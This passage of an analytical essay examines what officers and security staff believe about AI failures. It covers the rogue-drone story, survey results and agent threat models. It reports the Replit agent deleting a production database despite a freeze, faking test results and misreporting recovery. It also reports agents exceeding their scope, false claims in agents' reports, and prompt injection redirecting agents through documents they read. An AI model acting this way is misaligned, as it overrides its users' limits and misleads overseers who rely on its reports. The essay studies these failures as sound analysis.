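Hamilton's drone story would have lost little if it had been labelled as hypothetical. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains reward hacking with a clearly marked scenario, in which a system that has to reduce the sound of gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. That example is as easy to remember as Hamilton's.

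### After the correction

A correction does not always remove the belief it corrects. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. The readers first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a storage cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain things such as the thick smoke. They did this less often when the correction came with another cause for the fire, such as arson.

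Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2010) found that warning people about the effect in advance reduced it but did not eliminate it. A meta-analysis of 32 studies by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) found that the influence remaining after a correction was small on average.

The drone correction offered a replacement explanation, which should have helped. But Hamilton also said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". Someone who believed that military AI would turn on its operators could accept the whole correction and keep that belief.

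Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, quotes critics of autonomous weapons who said, even after the drone story was corrected, that it showed an urgent need for international law to ensure human control. They had some grounds for this, since a thought experiment can support an argument about what might happen. But Wood objects that the drone in the story was already under human control, because an operator could veto each strike. He adds that if the simulation had been real, it would have been an example of testing working as intended, and that public outcry over such results would teach developers to hide them.

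It is harder to find out whether soldiers and security staff kept telling the story as fact. Much of the defence press handled it well. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) opened with the Air Force's retreat from the claim, and DefenseScoop (2023) treated the episode as a miscommunication. Stratton and Kehrt, writing later for the military news site The War Horse, correctly said Hamilton had talked about a possibility.

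Some articles reported the denial under headlines that still made the original claim. Task & Purpose, which has a military readership, added the denial to its article on 2 June 2023, but in June 2026 the title was still *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. SOFX, a special operations news site, also reported the denial under a headline announcing an "alarming" drone attack on operators. An undated Asia Times article lists "the 2023 US Air Force simulation" beside drone attacks in Libya as though both had happened, but the writer may have finished it before the correction.

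None of these examples shows an officer or security official telling the story as fact after 2 June. Some may well do so in briefings or private conversations, which leave no public record, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody appears to have surveyed soldiers on whether they think the simulation took place. People who saw only the headlines would also never have read the correction, which would explain their belief more simply than the continued influence effect.

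### The tanks and the weather

The tank story is much older. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train it on photographs with and without tanks, and it correctly sorts a second batch that wasn't used in training. The Pentagon tries it on new photographs and gets random answers. Somebody then notices that the researchers took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

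Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, collected versions from several decades. Some are nearly identical, but across the whole collection almost every detail varies. These five differ widely:

| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sun and cloud | New pictures of the same woods |
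| University lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks in the 1991 Gulf War | Flattering publicity photos and blurred spy photos | Robot tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| Book chapter, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood copies | Overcast and clear days | A third set of pictures |
| Statistics textbook, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona and grey steppe | A failed demonstration to the military |
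| Interview with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Two rolls of film developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |

Stories in the laboratory chains mostly lost details, but this one also gained them. Gwern suggests that it began as a punchline without a proper set-up, so each teller had to invent how the researchers discovered the fault. Retelling also removed qualifications. The Dreyfus brothers, who were critics of AI research, called the story a "legend" in their 1992 article. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year in nearly the same words, but left out the word "legend".

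Several people have looked for the origin of the tank story. In *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger jefftk considered a widely used collection of tank images but ruled it out because the story was already in print by 1992. Gwern found a closer match in work that Laveen Kanal and a colleague did at the electronics company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. They built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method removed overall brightness, so the system probably could not have made the famous mistake.

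The best clue to the story's origin is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013. He remembered a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He recalled standing up afterwards and saying that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Gwern thinks that people in the audience repeated the remark until the possible flaw was reported as a real one.

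This is a plausible reconstruction, but it depends on Fredkin's memory of a meeting fifty years earlier, and he did not name the speaker. The classified reports could conceivably describe a failure. The theory that the story is a legend is convincing because in all that time nobody has produced a name, a date or a document for the event itself.

Many people who retold the story doubted it. One wrote in 1998 that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem perfectly. The writer had a point, since networks do learn from accidental features of their training pictures, and listeners who learn to ask where the pictures came from have learned something useful. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose project photographed 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. The program ignored the insects and relied on the patterns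 of bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day.

Gwern argues that people should tell true cases like that one instead of the tank story. People cannot learn from a legend how common or serious the problem is, and this one suggests that AI systems are toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot. The second objection matters more for AI agents. A network that confuses tanks with clouds fails every new test, but a coding agent may do good work all day and include one false statement in its report.

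A replacement legend may already be forming. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could spot the fault. An article the next year presented it as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, built an app with Replit's coding agent and posted about it as he went. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that it was covering up faults with fake data and false test results, and then he found that it had deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

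Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that rolling the system back to an earlier state would not recover the data, but he tried it and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit stated in its own quick-start guide that a rollback included database changes.

The recovery is the detail most likely to be lost or changed when the incident is retold. The Tom's Hardware headline repeats the agent's statement that it had destroyed all production data, but omits that Lemkin got the data back. The incident's title on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page includes "Leading to Loss of Production Data". Other writers mention the recovery but differ on who was responsible for it. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog site, credits Replit, while the software engineer Vanlightly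 correctly says that Lemkin performed the rollback against the agent's advice.

Writers also repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of the cause, as are the confessions in the posts on X. The post on the Spanish site compares the agent to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills to protect its mission, but nobody has shown that Replit's agent had any purpose of its own.

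Nobody appears to have measured how the story changed people's estimates of how often agents delete data. The best guide is an experiment on availability by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973), who played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. When asked whether they had heard more men's or women's names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

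The Replit deletion is a famous name in this sense. Practitioners could come across it in dozens of articles, posts and talks, and might then notice similar cases more readily. Vanlightly mentions coming across a second case a few days later, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted a user's files. Two such stories in a fortnight feel like a pattern, just as two reports of a well-publicised cause of death do. They show that such deletions happen, but not whether they happen in one session in a thousand or one in ten million. People who rely on famous cases could even underestimate the rate, because many such losses probably never become public.

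A famous incident probably misleads people more about which failures are most common than about how common any one failure is. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted his database once but gave him false information repeatedly. It invented test results, filled a database with 4,000 fictional people and was wrong about the rollback. He told Fortune that he should have challenged its statement that the data was gone. Someone who remembers only the deletion might protect the database but keep trusting the agent's reports.

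Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had deleted data from production, the live system that customers use. He announced an automatic separation between the two environments, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. A single true incident was enough to justify keeping an experimental agent away from live data, even if deletions are very rare, because the separation takes little effort and one deletion can do serious harm.

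### When one accident is enough

Engineers have long learned from single events. Wood describes six F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line in February 2007 and lost their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications at once. This one incident was enough to show, without a failure rate, that the software had a fault that needed fixing.

The Comet crashes of 1954 are also a warning against acting on a story before anyone has investigated it. In January a Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made changes to address every cause they could think of, with fire high on the list. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage into a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure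 inside to imitate flights. The cabin burst from metal fatigue after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Wreckage that the navy had raised from the seabed also showed fatigue.

For those ten weeks in early 1954, the engineers were in much the same position as people who have heard about the Replit incident. They knew of a real event and used professional judgement to choose among several plausible explanations. The inquiry differed because the investigators had the physical evidence, tested the explanations against one another, and published their reasoning for others to check. International rules now state that air accident investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for people to admit what they did.

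Accounts of this quality are possible for software too, because an agent leaves a log and researchers can run the same model again from any point in it. Anthropic did something close to the water tank test when its staff restarted Claude Mythos 5 from moments in its own hacking run and changed the evidence it saw. The public account of the Replit deletion consists of a customer's posts, the agent's statements about itself and a short explanation from the chief executive. Readers can learn from these that the agent could reach the live database, but not why it ignored the freeze.

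## What military officers and soldiers believe

Since 2013, researchers have surveyed officers, cadets and soldiers about AI several times, nearly always about AI in weapons or in systems that advise commanders. They mostly measured trust or willingness to use a system. They seldom asked what would go wrong and almost never asked how often it would. Most of the surveys predate the language-model agents that now help with military staff work, so the results apply to those agents only by analogy.

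### What changes an officer's trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and the Naval War College. The United States draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

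Lushenko used a conjoint design, a method market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. For each description, a computer randomly chose nine features: where the system operated, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it and which other country had it. After each description, the officer rated their trust in the system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

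Because the computer chose the features independently, the descriptions of fully autonomous systems should match the others, on average, in everything except autonomy. The effect of a feature is therefore a simple difference:

*effect of A compared with B = average trust with A − average trust with B*

Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 and systems that shared control with a human averaged 0.68, so full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09. These are the main effects, with the last column converting them back to the original scale:

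| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
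| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or France had it too.

Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, and some of their comments support this. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But even fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint of 0.5 on average, and systems that killed the most civilians scored just below it, at 0.47.

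The experiment measured trust. It could not measure what officers expect to go wrong, because Lushenko told them what had gone wrong, such as a system killing more than a thousand civilians. The results show how officers judge a known failure, which would matter after an accident, but they provide little evidence of whether officers would have predicted it.

It is also unclear which decisions the results apply to. The 2026 article presents them as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, while the Modern War Institute article presents them as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The scenario, in which army forces use a new technology against an enemy, fits the battlefield better. Lushenko argues that officers probably weigh similar things in both kinds of decision, and suggests that sceptics repeat the experiment with explicitly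 strategic scenarios.

In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the United States. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and accepted less accuracy, particularly when a system contributed a lot to the mission.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two war colleges in October 2023, dividing officers at random into five groups (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Four groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, with either a human or a machine overseeing it. The fifth read a version without those details. Everyone then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from 1 to 5.

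Officers trusted and supported strategic decisions under machine oversight least, with trust 18.8 per cent and support 18.3 per cent below the fifth group's. For tactical decisions under machine oversight, support was about 6.5 per cent above the fifth group's, and officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko considers this gap a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they do not believe in.

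A less worrying explanation is that an officer may expect a mine-clearing robot to miss some mines and still want one, because the alternative is to send a soldier. Lushenko defines trust as a belief that a system will perform reliably, but support also depends on what happens without the system. A commander's approval of an AI agent is therefore poor evidence that the commander expects it to work.

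### Willingness to deploy with robots

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The survey asked how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", and described four levels of robot independence.

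Only 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the robot when a human controlled its every function, and 6 per cent when it could perform some preprogrammed functions alone. When the robot could use force by preset rules in a defined area, 51.7 per cent were still willing or somewhat willing. About 47 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon, including 42 per cent of navy respondents, 48 per cent of army respondents and 50 per cent of air force respondents. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling, but their figures show a majority only if the undecided are counted as unwilling.

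The cadets also rated how important 13 possible risks were to their willingness. More than 86 per cent rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as important, compared with 83 per cent for safety, 75.5 per cent for loss of human control and 59.4 per cent for problems of accountability. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more cadets worried about systems going "rogue" than about who would be accountable for them.

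That may read too much into "loss of human control". A cadet could have been thinking of a jammed radio link or a failed stop button rather than an AI rebelling. The ratings are also a poor guide to how often cadets expected each failure, since a pilot can rate engine failure as important without expecting it on the next flight. The survey came closer than Lushenko's experiments to measuring beliefs about how AI fails, but the cadets chose from a list someone else had written.

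An older survey suggests stronger opposition in the armed forces. In June 2013 the political scientist Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans surveyed opposed letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. Opposition was higher among military personnel, veterans and their families, and highest among troops on active duty.

A sample of that size probably included only about five active-duty troops, so one changed answer would move their figure by 20 percentage points. That makes the result nearly worthless as a measure of military opinion. The finding about people with any military connection is more reliable because the sample included many more of them. Galliott and Wyatt also call the survey's wording leading and emotive, although the label "killer robots" made no significant difference when Young and Carpenter tested it on the public.

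### Finnish officers in 2023 and 2025

Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on Finland's general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69 per cent of those invited, had typically served for ten to fifteen years. They rated their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale, and about 68 per cent also explained their answers. They were told to assume that the law allowed each proposal and that other NATO countries had approved something similar.

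Three statements concerned AI. The boldest was that advanced AI could independently manage limited, precisely defined operations, "including giving orders to soldiers". Many officers objected that decisions about lethal force and legal responsibility must stay with a human. Some thought AI could command autonomous systems but not people. Others saw no harm in a machine giving an order when there was practically no alternative to the action.

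Another statement was that the officer could rely directly on a common operational picture, the shared map of a battle, generated by AI. The statement is about trust, but the officers' explanations include some reasons for doubt. Many would rely on the picture only if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought it would make fewer mistakes than one person. It is reasonable for a general staff officer to ask for test results and an explanation, but neither request is a prediction of what the system will get wrong.

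Between the two surveys, opinion changed most on whether armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025, most of the explanations officers gave favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would give an adversary the advantage. The surveys covered different classes, so the change may partly reflect who attended. The argument about adversaries also doesn't concern AI's reliability, so officers could support wider use without expecting fewer failures.

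### What soldiers expect to break

The best evidence on how soldiers form their beliefs about AI failures comes from the US Army centre that develops weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some answered in person after mock battles and others online. One of the four questionnaires asked 88 people to write advice for engineers designing fully autonomous lethal weapons.

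The weaknesses they named were mostly ones that affect any machine in the field: malfunctions, bad weather, flat batteries and lost network connections. They also expected such weapons to cope badly with unexpected situations, and worried about friendly troops and civilians. These expectations are sensible and probably come from years of using other equipment. For an agent that drafts orders on an office computer, batteries hardly matter, and the most relevant weakness is coping badly with unexpected situations.

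Soldiers also wanted a weapon to report its own status and explain how it reached a decision. This is reasonable for a sensor that can display a fault code. Relying on a language-model agent's account of itself would be riskier, because Yang and colleagues found many false claims in coding agents' reports.

In a smaller questionnaire, 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be in its own judgement before they acted on it. Another ten answered a pilot version that varied the rules on when they could fire. The average confidence required was between 70 and 80 per cent. In the written answers, however, soldiers wanted the system to tell friend from foe with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and some wanted no chance of friendly fire.

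An AI with well-calibrated confidence will be wrong about one time in four when it reports 75 per cent. The two sets of answers may still be compatible, because the confidence questions also covered steps before firing. It is equally possible that some soldiers thought "75 per cent confident" was a stronger assurance than it is. Mezzacappa and colleagues warn against relying on thresholds from so few people. They also admit that some of their questions were hard to read and did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons.

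Those thresholds are demands, not estimates of how often a system will fail. Soldiers did ask for such estimates, as success and failure rates from similar missions. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome and reports from other soldiers who had used the system.

### Reasoning from command

Officers learn to work through other people. A commander gives a subordinate a task, explains its purpose, sets limits such as rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force), and remains accountable for the result. Military writing on AI often starts from this arrangement. An article on the battlegroup in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional reading, begins with a single commander who is responsible for success and failure, regardless of help from staff or technology. A Modern War Institute account of brigade planning recommends AI as "artificial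 staff support, never as a substitute". The British study *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), based partly on interviews with defence practitioners and legal experts, treats legal accountability as a central issue.

Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a lieutenant distrusts a robot, the platoon will probably ignore it or leave it behind, whatever official guidance recommends. Soldiers normally build trust by training together, and Kendall's hour in the AI-flown F-16 was a short version of that.

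Soldiers who work with AI may come to treat it as a colleague. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) draws on a psychological theory that people attribute human traits to machines for three reasons: they know far more about humans than about machines, they want to predict what the machine will do, and they may be lonely. Johnson expects all three to be strong in combat, where survival depends on the team and the workings of an AI are hard to see. Soldiers might then mistake the machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence, feel less responsible for joint decisions, or blame the machine when things go wrong.

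Most of Johnson's evidence comes from civilian research, and he calls the evidence that such thinking causes accidents anecdotal. The soldiers in the US Army study did not see autonomous weapons as teammates or "battle buddies". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found West Point cadets less prone than the public to over-rely on an algorithm's advice, which is some evidence against the fear that officers will defer to machines. But these studies concerned weapons and target identification, and an agent that writes polite emails and apologises for its mistakes is much easier to compare to a junior officer than a weapon is.

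Nobody appears to have tested whether officers apply the command model to AI agents, or which failures they miss if they do. Comparing the model with documented failures at least suggests which failures to test for.

AI agents sometimes fail in ways that every officer can imagine in a subordinate, such as exceeding orders, misunderstanding the purpose of a task or losing contact with headquarters. Hamilton's story of the drone that killed its operator is essentially about a mutiny. Scope violations are common enough in the record that officers are right to watch for them, and the habit of setting limits before delegating a task is a good precaution.

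Officers who think of an AI agent as a subordinate find its false reports harder to spot, even though they know that people lie to their superiors. A captain who submits a clear, well-organised supply plan has usually counted the trucks, so a commander can reasonably treat good writing as a sign of care. A language model can write just as well without counting anything. It also has no career to protect and shows no embarrassment, so the commander lacks the usual reasons for suspecting a subordinate.

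Prompt injection is probably the easiest failure to overlook. An intelligence officer who finds the sentence "send your maps to this address" in a captured document will not obey it, but an AI agent may, because its user's orders and the document's contents both reach the model as text. A commander who thinks of the threat as forged orders might secure the channel that carries the agent's tasks but still let the agent read anything.

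Commanders also expect subordinates to learn from a reprimand and different people to make different mistakes. An agent without lasting memory can apologise for an error and start the next task without remembering it. If a headquarters runs twenty agents on the same model, all twenty may misread the same phrase in an order, and another agent that checks their work may misread it too. An agent may also inherit the access of the person who delegates to it, as Amazon's Kiro did from an engineer, whereas a lieutenant who is given a task doesn't get the colonel's passwords.

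### Agents in staff work

The US Department of Defense began introducing GenAI.mil, a set of AI tools for its military and civilian staff, in December 2025. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that GenAI.mil has 1.3 million users and that staff had built 100,000 agents by late April 2026.

There is little evidence about what these users believe. DefenseScoop interviewed current and former defence personnel, from senior officials to junior service members, about the platform's launch. Most were unsure how far to trust it, including with their data. The Pentagon had banned uploading personal data but had not yet issued comprehensive guides or formal training. Interviews like these show that some personnel are uncertain, but not how widespread the uncertainty is or which failures they have in mind.

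Military colleges and units have studied AI-assisted planning more than what the officers who do it believe. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college in which two students with a set of specialised agents did the same planning task as a staff of 14. The brigade planners who wrote for the Modern War Institute used AI tools to produce three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, and valued the time this gave the commander to think. Neither result shows whether the officers expected the errors they would need to catch. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with experts about how to test agents, not about what the officers who will use them believe.

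*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey that asked officials for a probability. Nearly half of those surveyed serve or have served in the Defense Department. Dozens of the officials put the risk that people will lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Someone who believes this could hold almost any view of how often a planning agent will miscount ammunition, so the survey does not show what officials believe about everyday failures.

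According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents. But an airman can also grow comfortable with an agent simply because no one has noticed it fail yet, so being comfortable with an agent is different from judging it accurately.

None of these studies appears to have asked where people learned about AI. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* describes a new elective, under way in April 2026, in which officers at the staff college build agents to solve real Army problems. These officers will probably see some of their agents fail. A colleague who started using GenAI.mil without training may know about AI failures only from the films and the story about the drone. Researchers could ask both kinds of officer what failures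 they expect from the same agent and where they got each idea.

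## What security professionals believe

While military officers who delegate work to an AI agent mostly wonder how well it will perform, security professionals are more likely to ask who could misuse it. They usually answer that question with a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, by what route, and to what. In everyday security work, the source of harm is nearly always an attacker, the route is a weakness the attacker can reach, and the target is an asset such as customer records or a payment system.

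### New agents in old categories

Security staff already have categories that fit AI agents. An agent that can open more systems than its job requires resembles an over-privileged account, and they would remove some of its access. An agent that works inside the company with an employee's access resembles an insider threat, a category that covers careless staff as well as thieves. *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026), an announcement from the British security company Darktrace, describes agents as "a new class of insider risk".

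Prompt injection fits the idea of a confused deputy, a program that someone without authority tricks into misusing its own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this comparison, and its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the agency is concerned that people who equate prompt injection with SQL injection are putting their systems at risk. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation. An engineer who thinks the two attacks exploit the same flaw may well expect a complete fix for prompt injection.

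Starting a threat analysis with an attacker can also narrow the failures people look for. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) examines whether ordinary security controls can go into the harness around a coding agent's model. Its threat model starts with malicious content in web pages, code repositories and third-party add-ons, and treats the other relevant risks as prompt injection or a consequence of it. This is a reasonable way to study attacks, but it leaves out failures that no attacker caused, such as an agent deleting a folder without being tricked into it.

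### A threat model for one agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), from an industry association, describes an agent that resolves IT tickets. It can use the ticketing system and a cloud console, the control panel for the company's rented servers. A security analyst might list these threats to it:

| Attacker | Route | Asset | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
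| Outsider | Sends the help desk a ticket with hidden instructions | Servers the agent can reconfigure | A person approves configuration changes |
| Curious employee | Asks the agent to fetch a file the employee may not open | Salary records | The agent checks the rights of whoever is asking |
| Thief with the agent's credentials | Logs in to the console as the agent | Everything the agent can reach | Narrow permissions and credentials that soon expire |
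| Someone who has broken into a supplier | Alters a tool the agent uses | Passwords that users paste into tickets | Staff approve and monitor each tool |

All four threats are plausible, but the Alliance's own example of what could go wrong involves no attacker. An agent trying to fix a fault gives itself higher privileges or changes a configuration without permission. It could also restart a server at the busiest hour, or close forty tickets as solved without checking whether any were.

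Some of the precautions would also help against an agent's own mistakes. Narrow permissions limit the damage a thief or a mistaken agent can do, and an approval step could stop a bad configuration change from either. But nothing in the table would catch the forty false closures. Somebody would have to check the agent's work to find them, and the analyst had no reason to list such a check because no attacker gains from the error.

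Official advice covers more than this table. The six-agency guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists five risk areas, according to the technology news site TechInformed: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The American cyber security agency's announcement of the guide (CISA, 2026) lists "emergent behaviors" alongside privilege escalation. A security team that follows the guide will therefore consider failures that involve no attacker. Interviews better show which failures security staff think of on their own.

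### What security operations staff had in mind

A security operations centre watches an organisation's networks for attacks, sorts the alerts and responds to the real ones. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from such centres at 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. All had used language models, and the interviews covered both tools that only answer questions and tools that act.

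The participants first proposed uses for language models, drew an ideal workflow and argued against their own design. The interviewer then showed them five risks with definitions: hallucination (inaccurate or invented output), bias, model drift (performance that worsens or falls out of step with changing conditions), over-reliance and data leakage. The researchers deliberately left attack techniques off the list.

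Many participants brought up attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from or consults) without being asked. The red teamers worried most about tools with powerful permissions. Before seeing the list, participants had also complained about unreliable answers, models that had no information about their company's systems, and decisions that nobody could explain.

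Over-reliance got the highest rating of the five listed risks in almost every interview. Also called automation bias, it means accepting a machine's output or action without the scrutiny it needs. Some participants had evidently thought about it already. One manager described colleagues who skip a review because the tool has been working well, then keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output themselves.

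Participants were far less interested in bias and drift. Many dismissed bias outright, and one head of security said that a technical system has no bias unless somebody builds it in. One engineer raised the clearest worry about bias, that a model would favour common threats and overlook a rare, sophisticated attack. Almost everyone connected drift with changes in how attackers behave, which is only part of the definition they had been given. They seem to have judged these less familiar risks largely by whether an attack would get through.

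This contrast is the best available evidence of what security staff do not have in mind, but it has limits. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the risks may have made them more prominent. They report how many people held a view in words such as "many" and "a few", so nobody can calculate how large the list's effect was. The list also contained no scope violations or destructive actions. Some participants thought of these themselves, including a manager who feared that a model might isolate a critical server and an analyst who did not consider an accidentally locked account a big problem.

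Participants most feared missed attacks. False alarms have long been the main burden in security operations, and one head of security described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. That could backfire, because participants also said time pressure and fatigue can make people stop checking, and extra false alarms would add to both.

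About half of the participants blamed wrong answers on missing context more than on the model. One manager's tool kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because nobody had told it about them. Context would have prevented that error, but not the false reports that Yang and colleagues counted, because those agents had produced the relevant logs themselves. Thurner and colleagues warn that their participants, who were experts in security, not language models, may have misjudged some causes. One engineer who used these models daily admitted not really knowing what they did in the background.

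Participants often based their confidence in remedies on expectation rather than experience. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before the model answers, but only one reported using it. Almost all thought running models on the company's own machines would easily prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their centres.

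### Four surveys and their incident rates

Surveys cover many more people than interviews, but security vendors paid for all four of the main surveys that asked about agent incidents.

SailPoint sells software that controls who and what can access a company's systems. For *AI agents* (2025), SailPoint asked 353 people with security responsibilities at organisations with at least 1,000 employees which actions "beyond its intended scope" their company's agents had performed. Twenty per cent said their agents had never done anything unintended, and SailPoint inferred that 80 per cent of companies had experienced such actions. The options included accessing unintended systems (39 per cent), revealing access credentials (23 per cent) and using the internet (26 per cent), which is a normal part of many agents' work.

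The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey of 445 IT and security professionals. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write it. Fifty-three per cent of respondents said agents had "occasionally or sometimes" exceeded their intended permissions, and 8 per cent said "never". Zenity's chief executive claimed that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but that figure counts everyone who did not answer "never", including anyone who was unsure.

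A few months later, the Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, funded the survey and contributed questions. According to *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65 per cent of organisations had an agent-related incident in the past year.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 65 per cent had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, made up of 29 per cent who reported measurable damage and 36 per cent who caught a near-miss.

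| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | 353 people with security responsibilities | Any action beyond the intended scope | No limit | 80% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Agent exceeded its intended permissions | No limit stated | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | The same people | Security incident involving an agent | Past year | 47% |
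| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Incident related to an agent | Past year | 65% |
| SecureWorld, on EMA's survey for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | Action outside the intended scope | No limit stated | 65% |

### Why the rates differ

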